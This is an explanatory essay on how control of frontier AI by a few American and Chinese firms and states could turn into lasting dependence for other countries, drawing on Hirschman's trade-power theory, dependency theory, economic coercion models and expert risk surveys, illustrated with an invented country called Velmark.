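# How control of advanced AI by a few states and firms could turn inequality into lasting dependence

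## What structural dependence on AI means

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes from a handful of firms in the United States and China. People, companies and governments in other countries use it on terms that those firms and their governments can change. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the two countries "producer states" and all the others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Dependence becomes structural when a buyer cannot do without a supplier, cannot replace it soon, and becomes less able to replace it over time. Scholars of trade described this pattern decades ago. Such dependence on AI became a practical worry for many governments in June 2026, when a US government order led one developer to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

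### Who supplies AI, and who can withhold it

In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) divide the industries that supply AI into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. It helps to treat chip design and chip manufacturing separately, because different countries lead in each, and to group data tools with models.

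Large models train and run on specialised processors, which are called compute together with the data centres that house them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) follows one such processor from its specification to its use. Nvidia, an American company, leads in design, and AMD is its main competitor on the open market. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA are the main suppliers of the specialised software needed to design a chip with billions of transistors. The US government can therefore refuse a foreign buyer both the processors and the tools for designing rival ones. Nvidia also has less visible control over buyers, because it decides whose orders to fill first when chips are scarce and controls the software its customers build on. A buyer who finds another chip may still have to rewrite programs and retrain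 engineers.

Chips are made mostly in Asia. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea to make its processors, and on SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for the fast memory that sits beside them. The most advanced factories need lithography machines from ASML, in the Netherlands. Each of these is a chokepoint, an input controlled by so few suppliers that withholding it does serious harm. Even a cheap chemical can be a chokepoint if it must be extremely pure and a factory needs a long time to approve a replacement. The United States is partly vulnerable at this layer because Taiwan or South Korea could cut off supplies to American chip designers, though their own factories depend on imported machinery and foreign customers. Marciniak calls this "asymmetric interdependence".

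Most users rent time on chips in data centres rather than buying them. The main providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or, in China and parts of Asia, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud company divides scarce capacity between its own services and its customers, some of whom compete with it. A government can also restrict foreigners' access to cloud computing, which gives it a means of pressure separate from controls on hardware exports.

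How easily a country can lose access to a trained model depends largely on whether the developer has released the parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that if the model runs only on the developer's servers, an administrative order can end access at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy in the contract, and the developer can do nothing to fix it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, given enough compute, and a copy already on a foreign server is hard to recall. But Chinese firms now lead in open-weight releases, and the Chinese government could restrict the next generation. A country that treats today's downloads as insurance would then be left with increasingly outdated models.

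Applications, such as a hospital's triage software or a bank's fraud-detection software, form the top layer. Their makers can cut off their own customers, but they also depend on the suppliers of every layer below. Marciniak grants that smaller models, open weights and rented capacity help new firms, but says these firms still need chips, a cloud and a way to reach customers.

Frost and colleagues find that the American tech giants, along with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, work in most or all of the five layers of the AI stack. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models but sell little compute or cloud, so they too depend on others. Countries tend to be more specialised than companies. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, mapped 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies and found that most economies specialise in only a few layers. A country that is strong in one layer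 can use it to bargain, while a country strong in none can bargain only as a customer.

### Inequality, concentration, dependence and lock-in

Arguments about AI and power often conflate four different things. This section uses an invented country, Velmark, to distinguish them. Velmark has eight million people, a busy port and a good technical university, but no chip industry and no frontier AI developer.

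At first, Velmark faces only inequality. American firms use more and better AI than Velmark's firms do, and earn more as a result. This gap would exist even if nobody in Velmark bought any AI. When Velmark's firms do buy it, they also face market concentration, because only three companies sell frontier models and they can charge high prices. This costs Velmark money, but the country can easily stop using the models as long as it uses them mainly for minor tasks such as writing tourist brochures.

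Five years later, the tax office, the port's scheduling and most of the hospitals run on one American company's model. Leaving would mean new software, retrained staff and perhaps two years of worse results, which no government in Velmark expects to survive. A buyer that cannot leave is dependent, even when there are many sellers. Competition among ten developers would get Velmark excellent prices, but it would add very little security if all ten answered to the same government or ran on chips from the same factory. Marciniak similarly argues that a second chip designer adds little resilience if both designers use the same foundry.

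Twenty years later, the university has closed its machine-learning department because graduates could find no work at home. The engineers who could have run a national data centre have emigrated, and nobody at the tax office remembers how to assess a return without the model. Velmark's voters want to end this dependence but have no way left to do it. This is lock-in, a situation that the people it harms can no longer reverse. Competition authorities often use the word in a weaker sense, for high switching costs, which describes Velmark in year five, but claims about catastrophe depend on the stronger sense.

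Whether a country moves from one of these to the next depends on three conditions holding together: the input matters, the substitutes are poor, and the country's ability to build substitutes shrinks as it adopts the input. The move is not inevitable. Velmark could have stayed poor but free to leave, or it could have spent heavily on a fallback in year three.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, because attackers already use it, and that firms cut off from it would lose productivity relative to foreign competitors. They call this exposure a future risk, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

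The quality of the substitutes depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, Velmark's tax office can move to an open-weight model with only minor, temporary inconvenience. The premium differs by task. On cyber tasks, Woodward and Rogoyski judge the gap between open and closed models to be "real but narrowing".

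The claim that using someone else's AI erodes the ability to build a substitute has the least support. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list technological dependency among the ways concentrated power could entrench itself. They say a society could come to rely on AI because the technology has become essential or because the alternatives have disappeared, but they give no measurements. The nearest evidence is a study by Ahmed and Wahed, cited by Marciniak, of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. It found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground during the rise of deep learning while lower-ranked universities lost it, and that unequal access to compute was an important cause. This is evidence that institutions without compute can lose the capacity to do research, but not that using someone else's AI causes that loss.

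Dependence has also led countries, including US allies, to build substitutes. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, other powers together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems: Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a restored GLONASS in Russia. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of catching up in AI. A navigation system that works in 2020 is still useful in 2030, but the cost of training frontier models grows two to three and a half times every year, so a country trying to match the leaders would have to keep increasing its spending.

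Firms and workers can be dependent too, not only countries. A firm can depend on a cloud company that is also its competitor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes a member of an AI start-up who had trouble renting processors because, in this person's account, cloud providers favoured large existing clients, many of them also shareholders. A worker can depend on an employer's tool. Marciniak cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which AI assistance raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average and helped the least experienced agents most. These agents would presumably also lose the most if the tool were withdrawn, and would have the least to offer another employer that didn't provide it.

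The party in control may be a firm, a state, or both with different aims. For example, a developer may want to keep a foreign customer that its government has told it to drop. Supply can also fail without anyone intending it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the frontier developers as commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings.

### Why specialists count it among catastrophic risks

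The case for calling Velmark's situation a catastrophe rests on permanence and scale. Velmark has had no explosion or plague, and its hospitals may even work better than before. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three components, all of which can hold without anyone dying: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the holders use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

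Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study to find out how seriously specialists take such a prospect. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated only those on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

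Eighty participants listed "power centralization" among their fields. The raters gave it a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, fourth of the 24 risks. Three risks tied for first, 0.02 higher: dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks. The raters put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 at 18.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), or 11 per cent with countermeasures. All participants also named the three risks that worried them most. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. One participant wrote of "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone".

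The 18 per cent is a fair measure of how worried specialists are about concentrated power in general, but it is close to useless as an estimate of the danger to a country like Velmark. The study's scale counts more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also a loss above $100 billion or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", so raters may have had quite different things in mind. The risk they rated, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", combines concentration with inequality and leaves out whether the buyer can leave its supplier. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The panel also came largely from richer regions. Of the 211 participants whose region is listed, 167 were in North America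 or Europe and five in Africa or Latin America. The ranking is little more reliable than the 18 per cent, since the confidence intervals of the leading risks overlap.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise a sharper objection to the logic in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: "Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment". They argue that anyone who claims one leads to the other must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Dependence alone isn't enough either, because people often hand decisions to others while keeping the power to take them back. In their view, disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. They also don't treat wide diffusion of powerful AI as automatically safe, since it raises its own problems of monitoring and control.

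This is the right test for any argument about AI dependence, but it is hard to meet. In Velmark's case the harm is fairly easy to imagine. The supplier raises prices until most of the gains from AI flow abroad, or the supplier's government hints during a trade dispute that it could disrupt the tax office's AI. Showing that Velmark could not correct the problem is much harder. It might switch to the other producer state's models, run an open-weight model at some loss of quality, pool money with its neighbours, lobby the supplier's legislature, or wait for a competitor to appear. Anyone who predicts lock-in has to explain what would block each of these options and keep it blocked. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that the dependence is permanent.

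Scale also matters. Their definition concerns humanity's influence over its own future, and Stead and Hobbs require the disempowerment of a majority of people. If a country of eight million people permanently lost its independence, that would be a tragedy for them, but it would meet neither standard. But most of the world's population lives outside the United States and China, so if the same thing happened to many countries at once, it could meet Stead and Hobbs's standard.

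## How trade turns into political power, from 1945 to 2026

Velmark, the invented country with no AI developer of its own, buys foreign AI because both it and the seller gain from the trade. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman explained how such a trade can still give one side power over the other. The side that would suffer less if the trade stopped can threaten to stop it. Political scientists and Latin American economists took up versions of this idea decades before most trade economists did, and economists have only recently built models that roughly quantify it.

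### Hirschman and his critics

Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1941 and 1942, after escaping Nazi-occupied Europe. Germany's economic pressure on its smaller neighbours before the war prompted the book. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up one per cent of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stops, the large country soon finds another supplier, while the small one has farms and mines with no customers.

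Hirschman thought trade could create political power without anyone planning it. In a passage reproduced in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), he wrote that Germany had turned to central and south-eastern Europe for trade before Hitler took power, because both sides were debtors with weak currencies. He saw power as "potentially inherent in such 'harmless' trade relations". Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, contrast his view with that of Adam Smith, who also saw that trade could make a country politically dependent but blamed the monopolies of his day. Smith expected free trade to run "in a great number of small channels", none of which would matter much if it closed, but Hirschman saw no guarantee of that. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", by which a state uses trade to stockpile materials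 and shift its purchases to reliable partners. A commentary on interest.co.nz describes the same behaviour in today's stockpiling of rare earths.

Hirschman measured a country's exposure by adding up the squares of its trading partners' shares. With shares in per cent, a country that buys everything from one partner scores 10,000, and one that buys equally from four scores 2,500. Competition authorities now apply the same measure to firms and call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed it for the layers of AI supply. The use of frontier models scored about 1,150, well under the 1,800 that US agencies treat as highly concentrated, while the most advanced lithography scored 10,000. The low score for models is reassuring about prices, but it is a poor guide to the danger Hirschman had in mind, because it is based on the shares of companies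 rather than countries. Calculated by country, a market split evenly between American and Chinese developers would score 5,000.

The 1988 article objects to Hirschman on the basis of bargaining theory. Unequal dependence does affect the price, because the party that needs the deal more will accept worse terms. But the stronger party has then already used its advantage. If it also wants a vote at the United Nations, it must give up some of the money, and it will do so only if the vote is worth more to it than the weaker party would charge. Whether such a swap is possible has nothing to do with how unequal the dependence is. On this view, a state can use the same leverage to get better prices or political concessions, but not both. The objection doesn't make Velmark safe, though, because a supplier that charges less than its customers would pay, as a firm fighting for market share might, still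 has leverage it hasn't used.

In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticized his earlier work for ignoring the forces that counteract domination. A weak country may want its freedom more than the strong one wants to dominate it, and it can concentrate its diplomacy on one or two partners while a great power has to attend to the whole world. These forces matter, but determination only helps a country that can bear the economic loss for long enough. Britain cared a great deal about the canal during the Suez crisis of 1956. As Clayton and colleagues recount, the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's foreign-exchange reserves while traders were speculating against the pound, and Britain withdrew its troops.

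### Dependency theory and the East Asian exception

Around 1950 two economists at the United Nations, Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer, separately argued that trade could hold poor countries back even if nobody threatened them. They thought raw materials tended to get cheaper over the long run relative to manufactured goods, partly because people spend a smaller share of their income on food and materials as they grow richer. They also argued that better methods on a plantation mostly make coffee cheaper for foreigners, whereas factory workers get higher wages when their methods improve. A coffee exporter would therefore have to ship more and more sacks for each tractor.

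A more radical school built on this in the 1960s. Kay, in *Theotonio Dos Santos (1936-2018)*, traces it to four scholars at the University of Brasília, who regrouped in exile at the University of Chile and wrote its founding texts there. One of them, the Brazilian economist Theotonio dos Santos, called a country dependent in *The Structure of Dependence* (1970) when its economy is "conditioned by the development and expansion of another economy". Dominant countries can grow on their own, while dependent ones grow or shrink in response to that growth, so a dependent country might do quite well for a time.

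Dos Santos distinguished three forms of dependence, based first on colonial trade monopolies, then on the foreign-owned mines and plantations of the late nineteenth century, and after 1945 on technology. In this newest form, multinational companies built factories in Latin America to serve local customers. They held the patents on the machinery and mostly refused to sell it outright. Instead they charged royalties or, more often, brought the machines in as part of their own investments, so the host country got the factory's output without control of the technology. A developer that rents out access to an AI model but never releases a copy keeps control in much the same way.

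Dos Santos's figures are weaker than his account of technology. Between 1946 and 1967 US companies brought $5.4 billion of new capital into Latin America for direct investment and sent $14.8 billion of profits home, or about $2.70 out for every dollar in. The profits were a return on everything the companies had invested up to then, not only on the new money, so the ratio is weaker evidence of extraction than Dos Santos thought. By his own account, the profits came to about 10 per cent of the investments' book value each year, which is not an extreme return. The comparison also leaves out the wages and taxes the factories paid. He put Latin America's losses from worsening terms of trade, excluding Cuba, at $26.4 billion for 1951 to 1966, but that sum depends on taking 1950 prices as normal.

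South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong then sold manufactured goods to rich countries on a huge scale and became rich themselves, which the stricter versions of the theory had ruled out. South Korea, poorer than much of Latin America in 1960, had overtaken nearly all of it by the end of the century, and South Korean and Taiwanese firms now control some of the chokepoints in AI hardware. Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that the South Korean and Taiwanese governments steered credit to exporters, limited foreign ownership and pushed firms to master imported technology, rather than simply opening their borders. Singapore, however, welcomed multinational companies and still prospered.

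Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president of Brazil, and the Chilean historian Enzo Faletto had already proposed a more flexible version of dependency theory in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969). They held that industry could grow in a dependent country, and that the outcome depended on domestic politics, such as whether local or foreign owners controlled the export trade and whom those owners allied with. East Asia's development refutes the claim that dependence always blocks development, but it fits this version well. Success there seems to have depended on whether a country learned to make what it had been buying. For AI, it is still an open question whether using foreign models strengthens or weakens a country's ability to produce its own.

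### Chokepoints and surveillance in networks

Hirschman's Germany dealt with its neighbours one at a time, when international financial markets had largely shut down. Today banks, telephone companies and websites connect through shared networks, which tend to run through a few hubs because everyone wants to join the network that everyone else is on. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that a state with legal authority over such a hub can use it as a weapon, which they called "weaponized interdependence". In Akimitsu's summary, the state can shut an adversary out (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from whatever passes through the hub (the panopticon effect).

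*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives examples of both. The United States and its allies cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, but the United States had enough influence over the people who ran it that it did not need to own it. The US government also pressed the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to the Chinese company Huawei.

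A frontier model that runs only on its developer's servers could give the developer's government both kinds of power. The government could cut a country off, and it might also be able to demand records of what that country's officials had typed. A country avoids both risks if it runs downloaded weights on domestic computers. Governments have already thought of AI as a source of this kind of power. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into three tiers for exports of AI technology. Clayton and colleagues cite an analysis that described the rules as a source of "leverage to extract geopolitical and technological concessions". The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May.

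### A model of economic coercion

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, combine Hirschman's idea with modern trade theory. Their "hegemon" is a country that can threaten to cut foreign firms off from inputs it controls. In the case of AI, the hegemon would be a producer state. In the paper's March 2026 version, every government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the firms respond before they produce and sell.

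A firm that accepts meets the hegemon's demands and keeps all its inputs, which is its inside option. A firm that refuses meets no demands but loses the hegemon's inputs, which is its outside option. Write V for what the firm earns with full access, V° for what it earns without the hegemon's inputs, and T for the payment the hegemon demands. The firm accepts only if

$$V - T \ge V^{o}$$

so the most the hegemon can take is V − V°. That gap is its power. The hegemon may take it as money, as trade restrictions or as political concessions, but all of them come out of the same gap, much as the bargaining theorists had said. The model is harsher than ordinary bargaining in one respect. The hegemon makes a single final offer, so it captures the whole gap, whereas two parties who haggled would share it.

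A hypothetical example shows how the two sides' interests differ. A bank in Velmark earns 100 a year if it uses the hegemon's payment system and 70 if it uses the domestic one, so the hegemon can demand up to 30. Suppose more banks around the world then join the hegemon's system, raising the 100 to 120, while fewer banks in Velmark use the domestic system, lowering the 70 to 60. The partnership now creates more value, but the hegemon can demand up to 60, which would leave the bank with 60 rather than 70. The hegemon benefits from a wider gap between the two earnings, while the bank's share depends only on what it could earn with the domestic system.

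The numbers move this way because of economies of scale. A payment system becomes more useful as more people join it, which is the standard argument for having one big system rather than many small ones. For the same reason, a national system that few people use stays small and inferior. A country therefore can't gain from joining the big system without also standing to lose by leaving it. Clayton and colleagues develop this argument for finance, but they say in their June 2026 article that it also applies to information technology and AI.

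The hegemon has good reason to encourage this process. In the model, it promotes foreign use of its service as much as a benevolent world planner would, because a more useful service lets it extract more. Unlike the planner, it also discourages the use of domestic alternatives, since weaker alternatives make it harder to refuse the hegemon's demands. As a result, the world uses the hegemon's system too much. A hegemon may also sell its exports below the most profitable price so that foreign competitors stay too small to be viable. Some government promotion of AI exports may follow this logic.

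### Putting numbers on the threat

Clayton and colleagues also derive a formula for the power of hegemon m over producers in country n. In its simplified form it is

$$\text{Power}_{mn}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_{G\in\{M,F\}}\Omega_{nG}\,\frac{1}{1-\varsigma_G}\,\log\!\left(1-\Omega_{nGR}+\Omega_{nGR}\,(1-\omega_{nGRm})^{\frac{\varsigma_G-1}{\sigma_G-1}}\right)$$

The result is the fall in the logarithm of profits when the hegemon withholds everything it controls. The sum runs over two sectors G, financial services (F) and everything else (M). The other symbols are:

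- Ω_nG, the share of producers' spending on inputs that goes to sector G;
- Ω_nGR, the share of that sector's spending that goes to foreign suppliers;
- ω_nGRm, the share of the foreign spending that the hegemon controls;
- σ_G, how easily buyers can replace one foreign country's product with another's;
- ς_G, how easily they can replace foreign products as a group with domestic ones;
- β, the returns to scale. At 0.8, using 1 per cent more of every input yields 0.8 per cent more output, and a given small percentage rise in input costs cuts profits by four times as much.

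Both σ and ς are elasticities of substitution, so a higher value means buyers switch more easily. The formula also assumes that producers spend a fixed share of their budgets on each sector, regardless of prices.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Velmark's producers spend 5 per cent of their input budget on AI services and 90 per cent of that goes abroad. Suppose also that AI is a sector of its own, that the hegemon withholds only AI services, and that β = 0.8, σ = 1.78 and ς = 0.89. Clayton and colleagues use these elasticities for financial services. They are not estimates for AI, which is not a sector in their data.

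When the hegemon withdraws, buyers turn to the remaining foreign suppliers, and the effective price of foreign AI rises by a factor of (1/(1 − ω)) to the power 1/(σ − 1). This price reflects how much worse off buyers are with a few imperfect replacements, and it would not appear on an invoice.

| Hegemon's share of foreign AI supply | Effective price of foreign AI after a cut-off | Log loss of profits | Share of profits lost | Share of national income lost |
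|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 times as high | 0.32 | 28% | about 5.5% |
| 85% | 11 times as high | 0.44 | 36% | about 7% |
| 95% | 47 times as high | 0.70 | 51% | about 10% |

The figures in the last column are much smaller because profits are only part of national income. In the model, the hegemon cannot take away what Velmark's workers and land earn, and in the simplest version of the model's accounts, profits make up 1 − β of income, or a fifth. Losing half of all profits would therefore reduce the country's income by about a tenth, which would still be a severe recession.

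These results depend heavily on the elasticities. With the values that Clayton and colleagues use for goods and other services, σ = 6 and ς = 3, the log losses in the same example would be only 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10, and even a hegemon with 95 per cent of foreign supply could cost Velmark no more than about 2 per cent of its income. The gap between the two sets of results is, in effect, the frontier premium. AI resembles ordinary goods, and the threat is modest, if open or domestic models can handle most tasks; otherwise it resembles finance. Log losses also rise in proportion to the share of the input budget spent on AI, so they would be a fifth as large for a country that spent 1 per cent rather than 5 per cent.

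The model covers the medium run, when producers have had time to rearrange their purchases after a cut-off but not to build a new industry. Its estimates therefore leave out the chaos of the first weeks and any recovery over a decade. It treats each target as too small to affect world prices, which is reasonable for Velmark but not for the European Union acting as a bloc. The published estimates use trade data from 2019, before generative AI spread, and mostly ignore indirect exposure, such as Chinese parts inside goods from Vietnam. Assuming a fixed spending share also understates the harm if hospitals cannot run without a cheap AI service. The most important omission for lock-in is that a domestic industry in the model is weak when few people use it but doesn't lose its engineers year after year. The formula can thus measure how much Velmark would suffer today, but not whether it could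 still escape in twenty years.

### Small alternatives, fragmentation and self-restraint

The table shows that power rises faster as the hegemon nears complete control. This is encouraging for dependent states, because even a small alternative supplier removes a lot of that power. In the same example, if suppliers outside the hegemon's control grew from 1 per cent of foreign supply to 10 per cent, the log loss would fall by half, from 1.09 to 0.54. A rival state that controlled that 10 per cent could threaten a log loss of only about 0.02, so Velmark would not simply become as dependent on the rival. But a hegemon with even 75 per cent of foreign supply could still do serious damage. The alternative must also be independent of the hegemon, which a European model running on American chips may not be.

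Clayton and colleagues give Russia as a real example. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. These steps probably did help, but China and India also kept buying Russian oil and gas, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

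Self-protection does harm when every country pursues it alone. Each country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave. In the basic version of the model, this continues until every country bans the hegemon's service and relies on its own. The hegemon would take the entire gain from using its service, so a country is left with only what its domestic alternative is worth, and its best choice is to make that alternative as good as possible. Everyone, including the hegemon, ends up worse off than if nobody had used coercion. Even so, dependent countries in the basic model do better by leaving than by staying and meeting the hegemon's demands.

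In the more general model, countries drift apart but do not necessarily separate completely, as they do in that simple version, and they can end up better or worse off than they would without a hegemon. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries should concentrate on true chokepoints and leave the rest of their trade alone. For AI, this favours shared alternatives over dozens of separate national models, each too small to be good. Governments have since begun both shared and national programmes.

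The hegemon can avoid much of this by committing to limit its demands. In the earlier example, the bank earns 100 with the foreign payment system and 70 with the domestic one. If Velmark expects the hegemon to demand the full difference of 30, it will keep its banks off the foreign system, and the hegemon will get nothing. If the hegemon can bind itself to demand only 10, Velmark's bank keeps 90 and the hegemon gets 10, so both gain. Clayton and colleagues prove that a sufficiently modest commitment of this kind benefits the hegemon in their basic model. They interpret institutions such as the World Trade Organization as a way for powerful states to keep customers by limiting their own power over them.

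The promise is hard to make believable. The model assumes that the hegemon keeps its word, but a government can leave an organisation or reinterpret a treaty. Clayton and colleagues themselves observe that both Xi Jinping and Donald Trump have used economic threats on a much larger scale than their predecessors. A producer state that wanted foreign governments to rely on its AI would need a commitment that its next leader could not easily undo. Releasing an AI model's weights comes close to such a commitment, but only for the models already released.

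## Early predictions that AI would divide countries, and the data since

Models of economic coercion assume that one country already controls something others need. Starting in 2017, years before the public could use a large language model, several writers predicted that AI would put the United States and China in that position, or would at least stop poorer countries from catching up. They based these predictions mostly on theory. Regular figures on how many people use AI in each country date only from 2025, and figures on how AI affects national incomes are still projections.

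### Lee's economic dependents

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, published *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* in the New York Times in June 2017. He thought general AI might be hundreds of years away, if it ever came, and worried instead about narrow tools, such as software that approves loans or drives trucks. He expected these tools to eliminate many jobs without creating others to replace them, and to earn enormous profits for the companies that made and used them. The United States and China could tax those profits to support people who had lost their jobs, but most other countries would have unemployed workers and no such companies to tax. Lee thought their only option would be to negotiate with whichever of the two supplied most of their AI and "essentially become that country's economic dependent", taking welfare payments while the supplier's companies continued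 to profit from their users.

Lee expected the industry to stay in two countries because more data made a better product, which attracted more talented engineers and more users, who supplied more data. Nine years later the leading developers are American and Chinese, but user data doesn't seem to be the main reason. Lee named seven internet companies that already dominated their markets, from Google to Tencent. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, and neither had many customers to learn from when it trained its first large models.

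The bargain looks too generous to the dependent country, and Lee did not explain why the stronger side would agree to it. A government can often tax foreign software sold to its own residents, in which case it may not need the subsidy. If it can't, because the supplier would leave and nobody could replace it, it has very little to bargain with, and the supplier's government has little reason to pay for the dependent country's welfare system.

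### The IMF's model of divergence

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built a formal model of this worry in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020). They use "robots" to mean any machine or program that does the work of people. The model has a rich region and a poor region with the same technology. The regions differ only in total factor productivity, or how much each produces from given inputs, which reflects such things as institutions, infrastructure and know-how. Goods and savings can cross borders, but workers can't. The rich region starts with 15 times the poor region's output per head, the ratio between the United States and low-income countries, and robots account for 4 per cent of the rich region's income.

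A firm in either region chooses between workers and robots. Robots cost about the same everywhere, but workers cost more in the rich region, so firms there use more robots:

$$\frac{Z_A/L_A}{Z_D/L_D}=\left(\frac{w_A}{w_D}\right)^{\sigma}$$

Here Z is the number of robots, L the number of workers and w the wage, in the advanced region (A) and the developing one (D). The exponent σ measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages are ten times as high in the advanced region, it has ten times as many robots per worker as the developing region when σ is 1, a hundred times as many when σ is 2, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

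Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots in both regions. A region that hardly uses robots hardly notices. Once investment has adjusted, output per head grows by

$$\left(\frac{1-s}{1-2^{\sigma-1}s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}-1$$

where s is the robots' share of what robots and workers earn together, about 6 per cent in the rich region at the start. Alonso and colleagues report the 39 per cent in the table below, and the other figures follow from their equations and starting values.

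| How easily robots replace workers (σ) | Robots' initial share of income in the poor region | Long-run gain in output per head, rich region | Long-run gain in output per head, poor region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 39% | 0.15% |

So far the poor region has lost nothing, though at the higher values of σ it has barely grown while the rich region pulled away. But it can lose while the economy adjusts. The rich region borrows abroad to build many robots and the offices and equipment that go with them, which draws savings out of the poor region. If σ is 3, the poor region's output falls for a time, and its wages take longer to recover than the rich region's. Interest on what they lent eventually compensates its people, who end up consuming more than they produce. A poor country that blocked these outflows would avoid most of the slump but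 give up nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption.

The loss can become permanent in a larger version of the model with two kinds of goods and two kinds of workers. In the rich region, 30 per cent of workers have more than a secondary education, compared with 2 per cent in the poor region. Robots replace only unskilled workers, so the goods those workers make become cheaper. The poor region makes nothing else, so it earns less for its exports. When robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the fall in export prices outweighs the benefit of better robots, and the poor region's output falls permanently.

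These results depend heavily on σ being well above 1, since at 1 both regions gain equally. The evidence for a high value is suggestive at best. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1 per cent higher wage was associated with about 1.65 per cent more industrial robots per manufacturing worker, but those robots were mechanical arms in factories. A study of American data that Alonso and colleagues cite estimated σ for information technology at 3.3, up from 2.5 in the late 1990s.

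The assumption that machines replace unskilled workers has held up less well. Alonso and colleagues point out that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price effect would reverse and help the poor region. Much of what people do with today's language models is skilled office work. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) classified a million conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in February. It matched tasks in the consumer app to American jobs, and workers who do those tasks earn an average of $47.90 an hour, above the national average. Cheaper legal advice and accounting would benefit a country that imports them. If AI replaces skilled workers, countries that sell office work abroad, such as India and the Philippines, have the most to lose.

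The model also leaves out market power. It assumes that anyone can buy robots at a competitive price and that nobody can withhold them, so it predicts inequality without dependence.

### The end of growth through exports

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) also discusses the monopolists Lee described. It begins with a country that owns little capital and sells simple manufactured goods, such as textiles, to pay for food. A new technology lets machines do more of the tasks in world production. Total output rises, which tends to raise wages, but workers receive a smaller share of it. If the loss from the smaller share outweighs the gain from higher output, the country's exports buy less than before and the country becomes poorer in absolute terms. The same reasoning applies to oil exporters if AI helps the world use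 less oil.

The argument is less bleak in the long run, because higher returns encourage people to build more capital, and more capital raises wages. Korinek and Stiglitz show that in a simple economy with only capital and labour, workers must eventually end up better off, provided the long-run interest rate doesn't change. Workers may not end up better off if something else is scarce, such as land, minerals or skilled labour, because its owners can take the gains.

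A government can tax the winners within its borders to compensate the losers, but no institution can do this between countries on the scale required. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that voters in the winning countries would agree to it. They add that information technology tends towards natural monopoly, so a few "superstar" firms in a few countries serve the whole world. The governments of those countries have little reason to protect foreign customers from high prices. Poor countries would then lose profits as well as jobs.

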